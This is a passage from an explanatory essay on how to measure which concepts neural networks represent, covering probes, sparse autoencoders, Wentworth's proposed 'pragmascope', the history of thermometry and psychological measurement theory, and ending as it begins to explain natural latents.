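# Measuring the concepts represented inside neural networks

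## What it means to detect a concept inside a neural network

Artificial neural networks are computer programs that learn a task from examples, such as sorting photographs or continuing a piece of text. Engineers design the learning procedure, but nobody specifies what the finished network should contain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces attempts to find out what networks contain back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that they can learn to spread a concept over several of their internal components. This field is now called mechanistic interpretability. In 2021, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed building an instrument for it, a procedure that takes in a trained network and reports which concepts the network represents, as a thermometer reports a temperature. Judging this proposal, or any existing tool, requires knowing what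 a correct report would be, which isn't obvious because "this network detects trees" can mean several different things.

Each layer of a neural network takes in a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them, applies a simple fixed function to each sum and outputs the results as a new list. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. In an image classifier, the first list holds the brightness values of the pixels and the last holds a score for every possible label. Training adjusts the weights until the scores fit the training examples.

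An activation is the list of numbers that one layer computes for one input, and each position in the list is a unit. The activation changes with the input, although the network's weights stay fixed after training. If a layer has two units, its activation can be drawn on paper as a point, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. With 512 units, the activation is a point in a 512-dimensional space, where lengths, angles and directions work in the same way.

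### The concept and its representation

A concept, such as "tree" or "temperature", is a summary of many particular cases. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether concepts are abstract objects, mental states or abilities. *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) treats possessing a concept as having certain abilities, and holds that this requires neither consciousness nor abstract objects. It also uses Gottlob Frege's distinction between a concept's extension (all the trees there are) and its meaning (a tree is a plant, has a trunk and usually has leaves).

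Someone who builds an instrument doesn't need to settle the dispute about concepts. The instrument detects a representation, something in the network that stands for trees, and this consists of numbers whatever "tree" itself may be. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a post by a philosopher, recommends two terms from the study of biological minds. The vehicle is the thing inside the network that does the representing, perhaps a single unit or a direction in activation space. The content is what it represents, here trees. The post also shows that interpretability papers use "feature" for both, sometimes within one paper.

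Finding the internal state that carries a representation (its vehicle) is mostly a technical problem. Determining what that state represents (its content) is harder. A unit that responds to trees also responds to brown vertical shapes topped with green, because in photographs the two mostly coincide. Räz gives the example of a unit that people have labelled "airplane", though the network may detect only a shiny tube with horizontal bars. According to *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), any serious theory of representation has to explain how an internal state gets one determinate content when it is statistically related to many objects and properties at once.

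### Three claims that "detected" can make

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets three conditions for saying that part of a network represents a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information to perform its task, and it must be possible for an activation to misrepresent the property. Harding proposed these conditions for language models, but they apply equally well to networks that process images.

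Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, supply a good case. They examined a network that had learned to sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene, such as ski resorts and airfields. Its training labels named scenes and never objects, yet some of its units responded to trees. To find such units, Bau and colleagues ran a separate program that marks which parts of a picture show trees, and compared its markings with the places where a given unit was in its top 1 percent of activity. The score is the area where both agree divided by the area that either one covers:

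IoU = (area marked "tree" and unit high) / (area marked "tree" or unit high)

They scored every unit against 1,825 concepts and gave it the label of the best match, leaving out matches below 4 percent.

That is a low bar, and *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects to it in an earlier version of the method, where the best units shown reach at most 30 percent overlap and few exceed 4 percent. The objection is fair when applied to the labels, but weaker against the claim that information about a concept is present. Bau and colleagues' airplane unit overlaps with real airplanes by only 9.0 percent, yet a simple threshold on that unit distinguishes airplane photographs from others with 85.6 percent balanced accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

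Harding's own definition of carrying information does not depend on single units. Let Z be the answer to "is there a tree in this picture?" and h the activation. The information that h carries about Z is

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z in bits before anyone looks at the activation, and H(Z | h) the uncertainty that remains afterwards. Nobody can compute the second term directly for a real network. What one can do is train a probe, a small classifier that predicts Z from h, and measure its average error in bits on fresh pictures. In expectation that error never falls below H(Z | h), so H(Z) minus the error is a floor under the true amount. If the probe does well, the information is there.

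The raw pixels, though, carry at least as much information about trees as any later layer does, since the network computes the later layers from them, and nobody would say that an image file has the concept of a tree. The network must also use the information, and testing that requires an experiment. Bau and colleagues forced chosen units to output zero and measured how the network's answers changed. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts respond to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Removing those four out of 512 lowered the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes from 81.4 to 64.0 percent. Removing the 20 most important units lowered it to 53.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing, while accuracy over all 365 scenes fell only from 53.3 to 52.6 percent.

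So the damage was specific, but it affected four concepts at once, and removing a unit that responds to trees may also remove other information it carries. Under Harding's stricter condition, the intervention must reduce what every plausible probe can read about the property, while leaving what probes read about all other properties roughly unchanged. A probe is plausible if it resembles the way later layers could read the activation. The network used the information only if its output then gets worse. Harding gives the example of BERT, a language model, choosing between "waves" and "wave" in a sentence about a man with some children. A researcher removes the information about singular and plural, sees BERT lose its preference for "waves", and concludes that BERT had used that information. But the same intervention may have scrambled the information about which noun the verb belongs to, which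 alone could explain the result. Harding concedes that the condition is demanding, and that which probes count as plausible is an open problem.

A second experiment by Bau and colleagues comes closer to the ideal for trees in particular. They switched off 20 tree units in a network that generates pictures of churches. More than half of the tree area vanished from the pictures, while other objects stayed and parts of buildings that trees had hidden came into view. But a generator runs in the opposite direction from a classifier. Its tree units act before the picture exists, so they help draw trees rather than detect them.

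The remaining condition is that the activation can misrepresent the input. Suppose a classifier is shown a photograph of a phone mast disguised as a pine, its tree units respond, and it answers "forest". On Harding's account, the activation misrepresents the picture if shifting it so that every plausible probe moves towards "no tree", while keeping everything else the same, improves the classifier's answer. A network whose activations carry no information about trees has no representation of them that could be wrong. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports this kind of error in a real classifier, which labelled a picture of gardening as cutting vegetables because one unit responded to the ground as if it were a table. That diagnosis is based on inspecting the unit's response, without the corrective intervention that Harding would want.

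*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains why a representation must be capable of error by drawing on the philosopher Fred Dretske, for whom carrying information is factive: a state can carry the information that there is a tree only if there is one. On that view, information alone cannot account for representation, because representations can be mistaken. *Representation in large language models* (2025) agrees that error happens but does not use it as a test of whether something is a representation. Harding wanted representation to explain success and misrepresentation to explain failure, but the paper replies that neither explains anything alone.

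Whichever philosophical account is right, an instrument should measure what the network represents, including its mistakes. If the network mistakes the disguised mast for a tree, a tool that returns "no tree" is reporting what is actually there instead of what the network represents. Probes are vulnerable to this error because researchers usually train them on the correct labels.

### The abstraction thermometer and the pragmascope

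All of this assumes that someone already has a concept such as "tree" in mind and looks for it. Wentworth's instrument would produce the list of concepts without being given one to look for. His post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) lays out a plan to build an "abstraction thermometer", an algorithm that finds the abstractions in an environment and presents them in a standard format. *The Pragmascope Idea* (2022) proposes measuring a system that has learned from the environment instead of the environment itself. The pragmascope (from the Greek *pragma*, "thing") would probably be a Python function. Its input would be a cognitive system, such as a trained neural network, perhaps along with the data or simulator the system learned from. It would return a data structure representing the "summaries" in the system. One could then run it on a different network trained on the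 same data and compare the results.

Why should there be anything for it to return? Wentworth's answer is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which has three parts. In the 2021 post they have names:

- Abstractability: a chunk of the world generally affects far-away chunks only through a summary that is much smaller than the chunk itself. If balls bounce around in a box without losing energy, chaos soon wipes out every trace of where each one started, and what is left to know is the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box.
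- Convergence: a wide variety of learning systems come to use approximately the same summaries, or subsets of them in the 2022 wording.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the things and concepts that people recognise, such as trees and cars.

Someone could accept the first part and reject the others. Compact summaries of the world might exist that networks don't learn, or different networks might learn the same summaries, but ones that no human has a word for. Later theorems give conditions under which two learners must share a summary. These theorems are about "natural latents", hidden variables that can be inferred from each part of a system on its own.

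The pragmascope depends mainly on convergence. A thermometer is useful because one number per object predicts which of two touching objects will warm up, and Wentworth wants a similar regularity for minds. If it exists, he expects different architectures trained on the same data to end up with subsets of the same summaries, and two systems with the same summaries to predict the same things accurately on new data. He also expects the summaries to look like recognisable concepts when people inspect them, and a system to predict well where the concepts on its list are involved but fail where missing concepts are involved.

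This last expectation is the strongest test of the instrument, because a single network could show the instrument to be wrong. If "tree" is on the list, the network has to be able to do something with trees, which in Harding's terms is closer to use than to mere information. But this is still a test of behaviour, and two networks can behave alike on all available data while working quite differently inside, so passing it would not show that the list describes the internal machinery.

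The plan is also circular. The pragmascope is a useful measuring device only if convergence is true, and Wentworth hopes to use it to test convergence. When a commenter asked whether learning systems must arrive at his formal notion of abstraction, he replied that the question was "not yet definitively answered" and that the pragmascope would largely allow an empirical answer. This doesn't necessarily defeat the plan, but if the pragmascope produced different lists for two networks, it would be hard to tell whether the hypothesis was false or the instrument was faulty.

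The largest gap is the format of the output. Wentworth's main answer in 2022 to what data structure should hold the summaries was "I don't know yet". He expected early work to avoid the question by translating the contents of one network into those of another without dividing either into separate concepts. He proposed an experiment of this kind and tried it on a simple classifier of handwritten digits, but a handful of images that the classifier got wrong or barely right dominated every effect. A rougher test on networks that generate images went better. Two of them, set to produce approximately the same image, roughly agreed on how it could vary, but he said this revealed little about their internals.

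One commenter argued that the hypothesis implies only that the information is somewhere in the network, not that anyone can conveniently extract it. Wentworth thought that his mathematics did point towards a fairly convenient form, but granted that it was unclear how to match its variables to parts of a real network. The choice of format also matters. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) relays David Chalmers's observation that a network could represent objects, properties or relations, and that loose talk of "features" hides the difference. For example, a plain list of words could include "tree" but could not express "the tree is behind the house".

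### Linear probes

According to Barez and colleagues, work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019, and by mid-2024 researchers were using sparse autoencoders to extract features from models with billions of parameters. Both methods usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) gives a version in which every concept has its own vector, and the activation is the sum of the vectors for all the concepts present. If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3) and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), then the activation for "dogs jump" is (2.6, 1.5).

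Now imagine a layer with two units in an image classifier. In this layer "tree" has the direction (0.6, 0.8) and "snow" the direction (1, 0), both arrows of length one. A photograph shows a good deal of tree and some snow, two parts to one, so its activation is

h = 2 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1 × (1, 0) = (2.2, 1.6).

Someone who measures the network sees only the pair (2.2, 1.6). A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds a constant and squeezes the result into a probability:

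p(tree) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Training adjusts w₁, w₂ and b on activations labelled "tree" or "no tree" until the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels. Suppose it ends with weights (0, 2) and constant −1.6. For the photograph, this gives z = 0 × 2.2 + 2 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 1.6 and p = 0.83. For a photograph with snow and no tree, whose activation is (1, 0), it gives z = −1.6 and p = 0.17. The probe classifies both photographs correctly, but its weights point at right angles to the snow direction, so that it ignores snow, and not along the tree direction. The direction a probe uses to detect a concept may therefore differ from the direction the network uses to represent it.

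The same numbers illustrate Harding's floor. If half the test pictures are like the first photograph and half like the second, the uncertainty about "tree" beforehand is 1 bit. The probe gives the right answer a probability of 0.83 each time, so its loss is −log₂ 0.83, or about 0.27 bits. The activations therefore carry at least 0.73 bits about trees. They actually carry the full bit, because the two activations differ, and a more confident probe would bring the floor closer to 1 bit.

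Suppose instead that the training pictures had all shown either snowy trees, with activation (2.2, 1.6), or neither snow nor trees, with activation (0, 0). A probe with weights (2, 0) and constant −2.2 separates the two groups, giving "tree" probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. But it also gives "tree" a probability of 0.86 for a picture of deep snow without trees, with activation (2, 0), because it has learned to detect snow. Räz raises this objection to every method that specifies a concept through examples. A set of examples is only part of the concept's extension, which is everything the concept applies to, and many different meanings fit the same part.

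### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is closer to the pragmascope than a probe is, because it doesn't need somebody to supply the concept. It is a second, small network that learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time. The dictionary usually has more entries than the activation has numbers, because a layer may represent more concepts than it has units. Each entry, called a feature, is a candidate vehicle for a concept.

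The SAE has two halves. An encoder turns the activation h into a list of strengths, one for each feature, and a decoder adds up the directions d₁, d₂ and so on in those strengths:

f = ReLU(W h + c)

ĥ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Training searches for the encoder weights W, the constants c and the directions that make the following quantity small on average over a great many activations:

loss = |h − ĥ|² + λ (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

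The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its copy. The second is the sparsity penalty, the sum of the strengths multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher sets. The directions keep a length of one, since otherwise training could make the strengths arbitrarily small by lengthening the directions.

The earlier photograph has activation (2.2, 1.6). In this example, the dictionary has three entries: tree (0.6, 0.8), snow (1, 0) and water (0, 1). With λ at 0.1, three ways of describing the photograph compare as follows.

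| Strengths | Rebuilt activation | Error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tree 2, snow 1 | (2.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| snow 2.2, water 1.6 | (2.2, 1.6) | 0 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| tree 2.6 | (1.56, 2.08) | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.90 |

The first two rows both rebuild the activation exactly, so reconstruction alone cannot distinguish between them. The penalty is lower for tree and snow, which is the correct description of this picture. The whole method relies on the hope that the correct description will generally have the lowest penalty.

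The penalty weight λ also affects the reading. When λ is 0.1, the best strengths are 1.97 and 0.97, slightly below the true 2 and 1, because the penalty favors smaller strengths. When λ is 4 and the dictionary is unchanged, the best description contains only tree, at a strength of 0.6. Snow is still in the photograph and the activation, but it is missing from the reading because the researcher chose a larger λ.

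The encoder has to compute the strengths in a single step, which can produce false readings. For this photograph, the weights (0, 1.25) for tree, (1, −0.75) for snow and (−1.33, 1) for water give 2, 1 and −1.33, and ReLU turns the last into 0, so the strengths are correct. But for a picture of only water, with activation (0, 1), the same encoder gives 1 for water and 1.25 for tree. This happens because three directions in two dimensions inevitably interfere with each other. Training on many pictures would reduce such false readings by adjusting the weights and constants, but would make other readings somewhat less accurate.

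An SAE returns a list of strengths and directions, without any words. A researcher typically names a feature by looking at the inputs on which it is strongest and deciding what they have in common. A name such as "tree" is therefore based on what a person saw in a handful of photographs, which brings back Räz's problem with examples. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) adds that a coherent set of top pictures does not establish that the feature influences what the network does next. For this reason *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats SAE features as hypotheses, to be tested by changing them and watching the model's behaviour.

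## What thermometers and psychological tests show about measurement

In *What Makes A Good Measurement Device?*, Wentworth uses the thermometer to argue about what makes any instrument worth having. When two bodies touch and exchange heat only with each other, the one that had the higher thermometer reading cools and the other warms. This works for soup, iron bars and bath water. A hundred readings, one for each of a hundred bodies, predict what will happen in all 4,950 possible pairs.

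Such a number didn't have to exist. Wentworth imagines a world with different physics, in which heat flows from red things to blue ones, from blue to green, and from green back to red. No thermometer could work there, because red would need a higher number than blue, blue than green, and green than red. Whether a thermometer is useful therefore depends on an empirical invariant, a regularity that happens to hold across very many systems.

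He derives two requirements from this. The output must be simple and legible, so that people agree on what it means and what they may do with it. A number meets this requirement far better than a sentence such as "this part mostly seems to respond to vehicles". The output must also be reproducible, which for him means that it predicts something almost deterministically in a broad range of contexts, not just that measuring twice gives the same reading.

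Wentworth thinks many proposals for automating interpretability fail both requirements. Under these proposals, researchers would study parts of a network, write down what each part appears to do, and train a second network to produce such descriptions. The equivalent for heat would be to have many people stick their fingers into things and say how hot they are, then train a network to imitate them. That would automate the work without discovering anything, whereas Wentworth thinks most of a thermometer's value comes from the regularity somebody noticed.

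The contact rule depends only on the order of the readings, a limitation he doesn't discuss. If we squared every Kelvin temperature, the body that cools would still have the higher number. The rule therefore justifies saying that one body is hotter than another, but not by how many degrees, which turned out to be harder to justify.

### How thermometers became trustworthy

The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang tells this history in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) explains Chang's point that scientists had to make phenomena stable before they could use them to measure anything.

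A temperature scale needs fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature. NYU's lecture notes on the book *Inventing Temperature* list early candidates such as melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water that a hand could endure. Boiling water was also unreliable. When the Royal Society appointed a committee on its temperature in 1776, the best thermometers differed by several degrees Fahrenheit. Air pressure accounted for part of this difference. The vessel also mattered. In 1812, Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.232 °C in glass and at 100.000 °C in metal. Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to get the dissolved air out of the water, which then reached 112.2 °C before boiling explosively.

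The practical solution was to hold the thermometer in the steam. François Marcet confirmed in 1842 that even when water boiled at over 105 °C, the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100. About forty years later, John Aitken showed that this worked partly by luck. Without dust, steam can cool below its normal condensation point and remain steam, but ordinary air is nearly always dusty enough to prevent this. Wentworth writes of "noticing" a regularity, which leaves out much of this work.

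Fixed points don't determine how to assign temperatures between them. Someone who can see only the height Y of a liquid in a tube needs a law, X = f(Y), to infer the temperature X. But they can't test this law without already knowing X, which Chang calls the problem of nomic measurement. According to the NYU notes, when a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer 26, although all three agree at 0 and 100. Mercury and alcohol still rank bodies in the same order, so the contact rule can't decide between them.

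De Luc tried to decide between thermometer fluids by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature of the mixture. On his scale, where water boils at 80, one mixture should have been at 40.0. The mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol 33.7 and the water 19.2, so mercury seemed the best choice. But the calculation assumed that every degree of warming takes the same amount of heat, and checking that assumption required a trustworthy thermometer. John Dalton, who held a different theory of heat, rejected it.

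Henri Victor Regnault published a more modest test in 1847. If a type of thermometer is any good, he reasoned, all thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other. He therefore varied things that ought not to matter, such as the glass around the mercury (all figures in °C):

| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 0 |
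| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 | 0.60 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 | 2.95 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 | 6.50 |

The mercury thermometers agreed at 100 °C but were 6.5 degrees apart at 350 °C. Regnault then compared two air thermometers filled at different densities, and up to about 340 °C they never differed by more than 0.29 degrees. A thermometer filled with a different gas differed from the air thermometer by 2.95 degrees, so he could not trust gases in general. He chose air for all temperatures above 100 °C.

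This test requires no theory of heat, only the assumption that a body has one temperature at a time. It cannot prove that air thermometers give the true temperature, because two types of thermometer might each pass and still disagree with each other. Even so, it is the part of this history that applies most directly to neural networks. Training a sparse autoencoder involves choices that should not matter, such as its random starting weights, and researchers can vary these without first deciding what a concept is.

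Chang calls this process epistemic iteration. People start with an existing standard, use it to build a better one, and then use the new standard to correct the old. For temperature, the first standard was human touch. Someone who puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then both in lukewarm water, feels two different temperatures. A thermoscope, which shows differences in temperature but has no numbers, shows that the lukewarm water is the same temperature throughout. People could trust the thermoscope over their hands in this case because the two agreed in most others.

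Later standards supported each other in a similar way. In 1837, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury as −40.5 °C using a thermocouple, which measures temperature through an electric current. He had compared the thermocouple with an air thermometer, and six alcohol thermometers gave readings within half a degree of his result. William Thomson then derived an absolute temperature scale from the theory of heat engines and revised it in light of James Joule's work on energy. *On a Practical Constant-Volume Air Thermometer* records that experiments by Joule and Thomson showed Regnault's air thermometers agreed with this scale in practice.

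The history only partly supports Wentworth. A network trained on reports of how hot things feel to the finger would have learned the illusion of the two hands, with nothing to correct it. But thermometry began with such reports, and the regularity became precise only as the instruments did. So the circularity of his plan for the pragmascope does not necessarily make the plan unworkable, since thermometry had the same kind of circularity and overcame it by comparing many imperfect instruments.

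### From a reading to a claim

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* distinguishes an instrument's reading from the outcome of a measurement. A reading is a fact about the instrument, for example that a thermometer's column is 140 mm high. An outcome is a claim about the thing being measured, for example that a tub of water is at 50 °C, give or take a degree. The measurand is the quantity the claim is about, here the water's temperature.

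Calibration connects the two. It establishes how readings correspond to values of the measurand, usually by trying the instrument where the value is already known. If the column is 40 mm high in melting ice and 240 mm high in steam, the simplest calibration is

temperature = 100 × (height − 40) / (240 − 40),

which turns 140 mm into 50 °C if the liquid expands evenly.

Uncertainty is the range of values that someone could reasonably attribute to the quantity being measured, given the reading and everything known about the instrument. Repeating the measurement reveals only part of this uncertainty. A mercury thermometer might show 354 °C every time, but someone who doesn't know what type of glass it is made of should allow for an error of several degrees, according to Regnault's figures.

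Repeating a measurement can reveal even less with interpretability tools. A trained sparse autoencoder computes the same feature strengths every time it is applied to the same activation, so its readings have practically no scatter. Nearly all the uncertainty lies in the inference from "feature 2 has strength 1.97" to "the network represents trees". Some of that uncertainty comes from defining too vaguely what is being measured. If one tool tests whether the network contains information about trees and another tests whether the network uses that information, their results may seem to conflict even though they measure different things.

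The conclusions we can draw from a number also depend on its scale type. In 1946, the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how one can change all the numbers without losing information about the objects measured.

| Scale | Permitted changes | Example | A claim that survives them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | any one-to-one relabelling | species | these two are the same |
| Ordinal | any strictly increasing function | Mohs hardness of minerals | this one is harder |
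| Interval | x → ax + b, with a > 0 | Celsius temperature | this rise was twice that one |
| Ratio | x → ax, with a > 0 | length | this is twice as long |
| Absolute | none | a count | there are three more |

A statement is meaningful, in the technical sense, only if no permitted change of scale can make it switch between true and false. *Discourse on measurement* (Pedersen, Kellen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the statement that a patient's temperature is 2 percent higher than yesterday. The statement is true in Celsius if the temperature rose from 37.0 to 37.74 °C, but it is false in Fahrenheit, where the same change is from 98.6 to 99.9 °F, a rise of 1.4 percent.

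Replicating a result doesn't fix this problem. Pedersen and colleagues describe a memory experiment in which a longer delay lowers recall by 0.30 after little study and by 0.16 after a lot. Even if every replication found the same numbers, it wouldn't follow that the less-studied memories decayed faster. Both sets of memories could have weakened by the same amount if the curve relating memory strength to recall flattens near the top.

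The linear probe from the earlier example has the same difficulty. It gave a tree photograph a probability of 0.83 and a snow photograph 0.17, a ratio of about five. Doubling all the probe's weights and its constant changes the probabilities to 0.96 and 0.04, a ratio of about 25, but keeps their order. The probabilities are meaningful as predictions of the label, and one can check them against the pictures. But only their order is meaningful as a measure of how strongly the network represents trees, so they don't show that the first activation contains five times as much "tree" as the second. Activations themselves allow comparable changes, since one can often rescale a unit and adjust the next layer's weights without affecting any output.

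### Construct validity

Psychologists rarely have anything like the contact rule. *On the philosophical foundations of psychological measurement* (Maul, Irribarra and Wilson, 2016) points out that attributes such as anxiety depend on culture and history, which makes invariant relations between them unlikely. Some scholars it cites doubt that psychology has ever measured anything.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed a different standard, construct validity, in the 1950s. A construct is an abstract representation of the attribute a test is meant to measure. A theory of anxiety, for example, might predict that anxiety rises before exams, falls with treatment and has little to do with vocabulary. An anxiety test is then valid to the extent that its scores fit this "nomological network" of expected relations. No single relation has to be very strong. Wentworth's expectations for the pragmascope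 look more like such a network than like the contact rule.

Psychology's closest equivalent to a physical invariant is the Rasch model. It applies to tests made up of right-or-wrong questions, and sets the probability of a correct answer at

P(correct) = σ(ability − difficulty),

where σ is the same squeezing function as in a linear probe. On a question of difficulty 1, a reader with ability 2 has a 73 percent chance and a reader with ability 1 has a 50 percent chance. The logarithms of their odds differ by 1 on this question and, if the model is right, by 1 on every other question, however hard. That is a strong prediction, and test data can refute it. Denny Borsboom and Gideon Mellenbergh used models of this kind to answer Joel Michell, who had accused psychologists of assuming that mental attributes are quantities without ever checking. But even a perfect fit wouldn't tell anyone whether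 the questions measure reading comprehension or, say, practice at taking tests.

Under Borsboom's own, stricter definition of validity, the attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause the differences in the readings. Correlation alone is not enough, as Pedersen and colleagues illustrate with a one-question survey asking how many Beach Boys records people have bought. The answers would probably predict arthritis, because both correlate with age. Nobody would call the survey a measurement of health, and by Borsboom's definition it isn't one, because arthritis doesn't make people buy records.

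This example is also awkward for Wentworth if he requires only prediction. He can reply that the prediction must hold in a broad range of contexts. Randomly chosen twenty-year-olds who are given the records will not develop arthritis, whereas the contact rule still holds for a body that someone has just heated. This reply works, but it makes interventions an essential part of the test.

One half of Borsboom's definition is almost too easy to satisfy in a neural network, because any tool that computes its reading from the activations will respond when they change. It is harder to show that the tool responds to the representation of trees and not to that of snow. The other half assumes that the attribute exists, but a pragmascope is supposed to test whether it does.

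In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, Freiesleben (2026) prefers the nomological approach for tests of what language models can do, partly because it avoids strong assumptions about what exists. That makes sense for a capability like "reasoning". But the approach would give Wentworth less than he wants, since he hypothesizes that certain concepts are there to be found. One commenter on his post similarly wrote that "We do not get to choose the ontology".

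Pedersen and colleagues make a different criticism of construct validity. They think it appeals to scientists who want measures with as little theory as possible, and that this leads to measures nobody understands. In their example, studies of police line-ups based on a measure called "probative value" found that witnesses did better when they saw suspects one at a time. By 2013, a third of US police precincts had adopted this procedure. Later research overturned the result using measures from signal detection theory, which models how people tell a signal from noise.

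### The dispute over human reports

A commenter on Wentworth's post objects that the analogy with fingers begs the question. The temperature of water is a property of the water, but its perceived temperature also depends on the person, and the way to measure perceived temperature is to ask people. If something exists only in people's heads, their reports may be the most valid measure of it, and would predict other things reliably, though far from deterministically.

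There is good evidence that people's ratings of their feelings can predict what they do. *The scientific value of numerical measures of human feelings* (Kaiser and Oswald, 2022) used about 700,000 observations of people in three countries over four decades. A single rating, such as "8 out of 10" for happiness, predicted more than a collection of socioeconomic factors did, even though the paper calls such numbers "made-up". People who gave lower ratings were more likely to later leave a job, a partner or a neighbourhood, and the relationship was close to linear. Scientific American's *How People Rate Pizza, Jobs and Relationships* reports that people in this work who rated their job 6 out of 7 had a 10 percent chance of quitting.

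Kaiser and Oswald conclude that people can somehow use a numerical scale for feelings although no true scale exists. Pedersen and colleagues reject this conclusion, because a number can predict something without measuring it. They add that people arguably can't be wrong about how sad they are, and that it makes little sense to speak of measuring where error is impossible. Ratings and actions could also have a straight-line relationship even if each is related to feelings by a different curve, so the straight line doesn't establish that the ratings measure feelings.

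The Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales* says that ratings work like degrees only if each step stands for an equal change in feeling and each point means the same to everybody. *A Happy Probability* (2024) suggests asking how closely ratings meet these conditions, instead of whether they meet them exactly. That seems the better question, since Regnault's air thermometers didn't agree exactly either.

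Another commenter defends Wentworth with a different argument. Human reports presumably combine whatever information is useful in the situations people usually meet, but nobody can specify that information, so nobody can predict what people will report in other situations. A network trained to copy the reports has the same problem and adds errors of its own. Regnault's mercury thermometers had a similar problem, since nobody could tell from their agreement at 100 °C that they would disagree at 350 °C.

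For neural networks, the objection holds for naming a pattern but not for detecting it. What a layer computes doesn't depend on what any observer thinks, and researchers can be wrong about it, as with Räz's "airplane" unit. But whether a pattern is close enough to what people call an airplane does depend on people. The third part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, that networks learn concepts humans recognise, can't be tested without asking people.

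### Where the physical analogy breaks down

Regnault did his work on thermometers before the laws of heat were settled. This counts against one commenter's view that the analogy fails because scientists can measure weight and temperature only thanks to known laws. A more serious difference is that there is nothing like contact between networks. A thermometer works because it comes to the same temperature as whatever it touches. This regularity both produces its readings and makes them useful. Nothing comparable makes a sparse autoencoder's dictionary match the concepts of the network it reads.

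Temperature is also a single number that can be determined from any small part of a body in equilibrium, which makes it an example of a natural latent. The pragmascope would return a structure of concepts, and until someone settles its format, we can't tell which changes to that structure are permitted, and so which statements about it are meaningful. Some concepts may not suit a common format. Nancy Cartwright and Rosa Runhardt argue that concepts such as poverty have too many aspects to measure on one scale without losing part of their meaning. The same is probably true of "honesty", though perhaps not of "tree".

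In other respects, researchers who study networks are better off than either Regnault or the psychologists. They can copy a network exactly, record every activation, run it again on the same input and change one internal quantity to see its effect. This makes comparability tests and causal tests relatively easy. Fixed points are harder to get. Nobody knows in advance which concepts an ordinary trained network contains, so researchers have to create fixed points by building networks whose contents they already know.

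## Theorems on the concepts two systems must share

A thermometer is useful because of a rule about pairs of bodies in contact. A rule about pairs of minds could make the pragmascope useful in a similar way. If two systems that make the same predictions had to share certain concepts, people could learn something about one network from a report on the other. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves a rule of this kind, but only for idealised agents rather than neural networks, and only for concepts that meet two conditions.

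Any such rule has to overcome a problem that the philosopher W. V. O. Quine made famous, which is that two models can agree on every testable prediction and still have entirely different internal structures. Yet human concepts do seem to converge. Babies learn new words from a handful of examples, and Wentworth and Lorell infer from this that babies do nearly all the work of finding possible referents before they hear the word. This is evidence that convergence happens, but Wentworth and Lorell wanted to know what would guarantee it.

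### Mediation and redundancy

Alice and Bob each learn a probability model of the same environment. Their models assign the same probability to every combination of values of two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each model also contains latent variables, which are unobserved quantities that explain the observed ones. Alice's latents may be completely different from Bob's.

Suppose the environment consists of holiday photographs, each torn down the middle. X₁ is the main thing in the left half, X₂ is the main thing in the right half, and both agents have learned these probabilities:

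| Left half | moss | trunk | waves | boat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pine | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| fern | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| sand | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| shell | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The table has two blocks. Pines and ferns appear only with moss and trunks, while sand and shells appear only with waves and boats. Alice's latent, Λ, is the block's label, either "forest" or "beach".

Mediation means that the latent accounts for everything the two observables have to do with each other. Given its value, they are independent:

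P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

Among the forest photographs, two thirds have a pine on the left and half have moss on the right. If the two halves are independent within this group, pine and moss should appear together in one third of the photographs, and they do (0.20 out of 0.60). The other cells also match the frequencies expected under independence. Wentworth and Lorell require Bob's latents, as well as Alice's, to satisfy mediation, because people who build such models usually want them to explain how the observables are related.

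Redundancy means that each observable is enough to work out the latent without the other:

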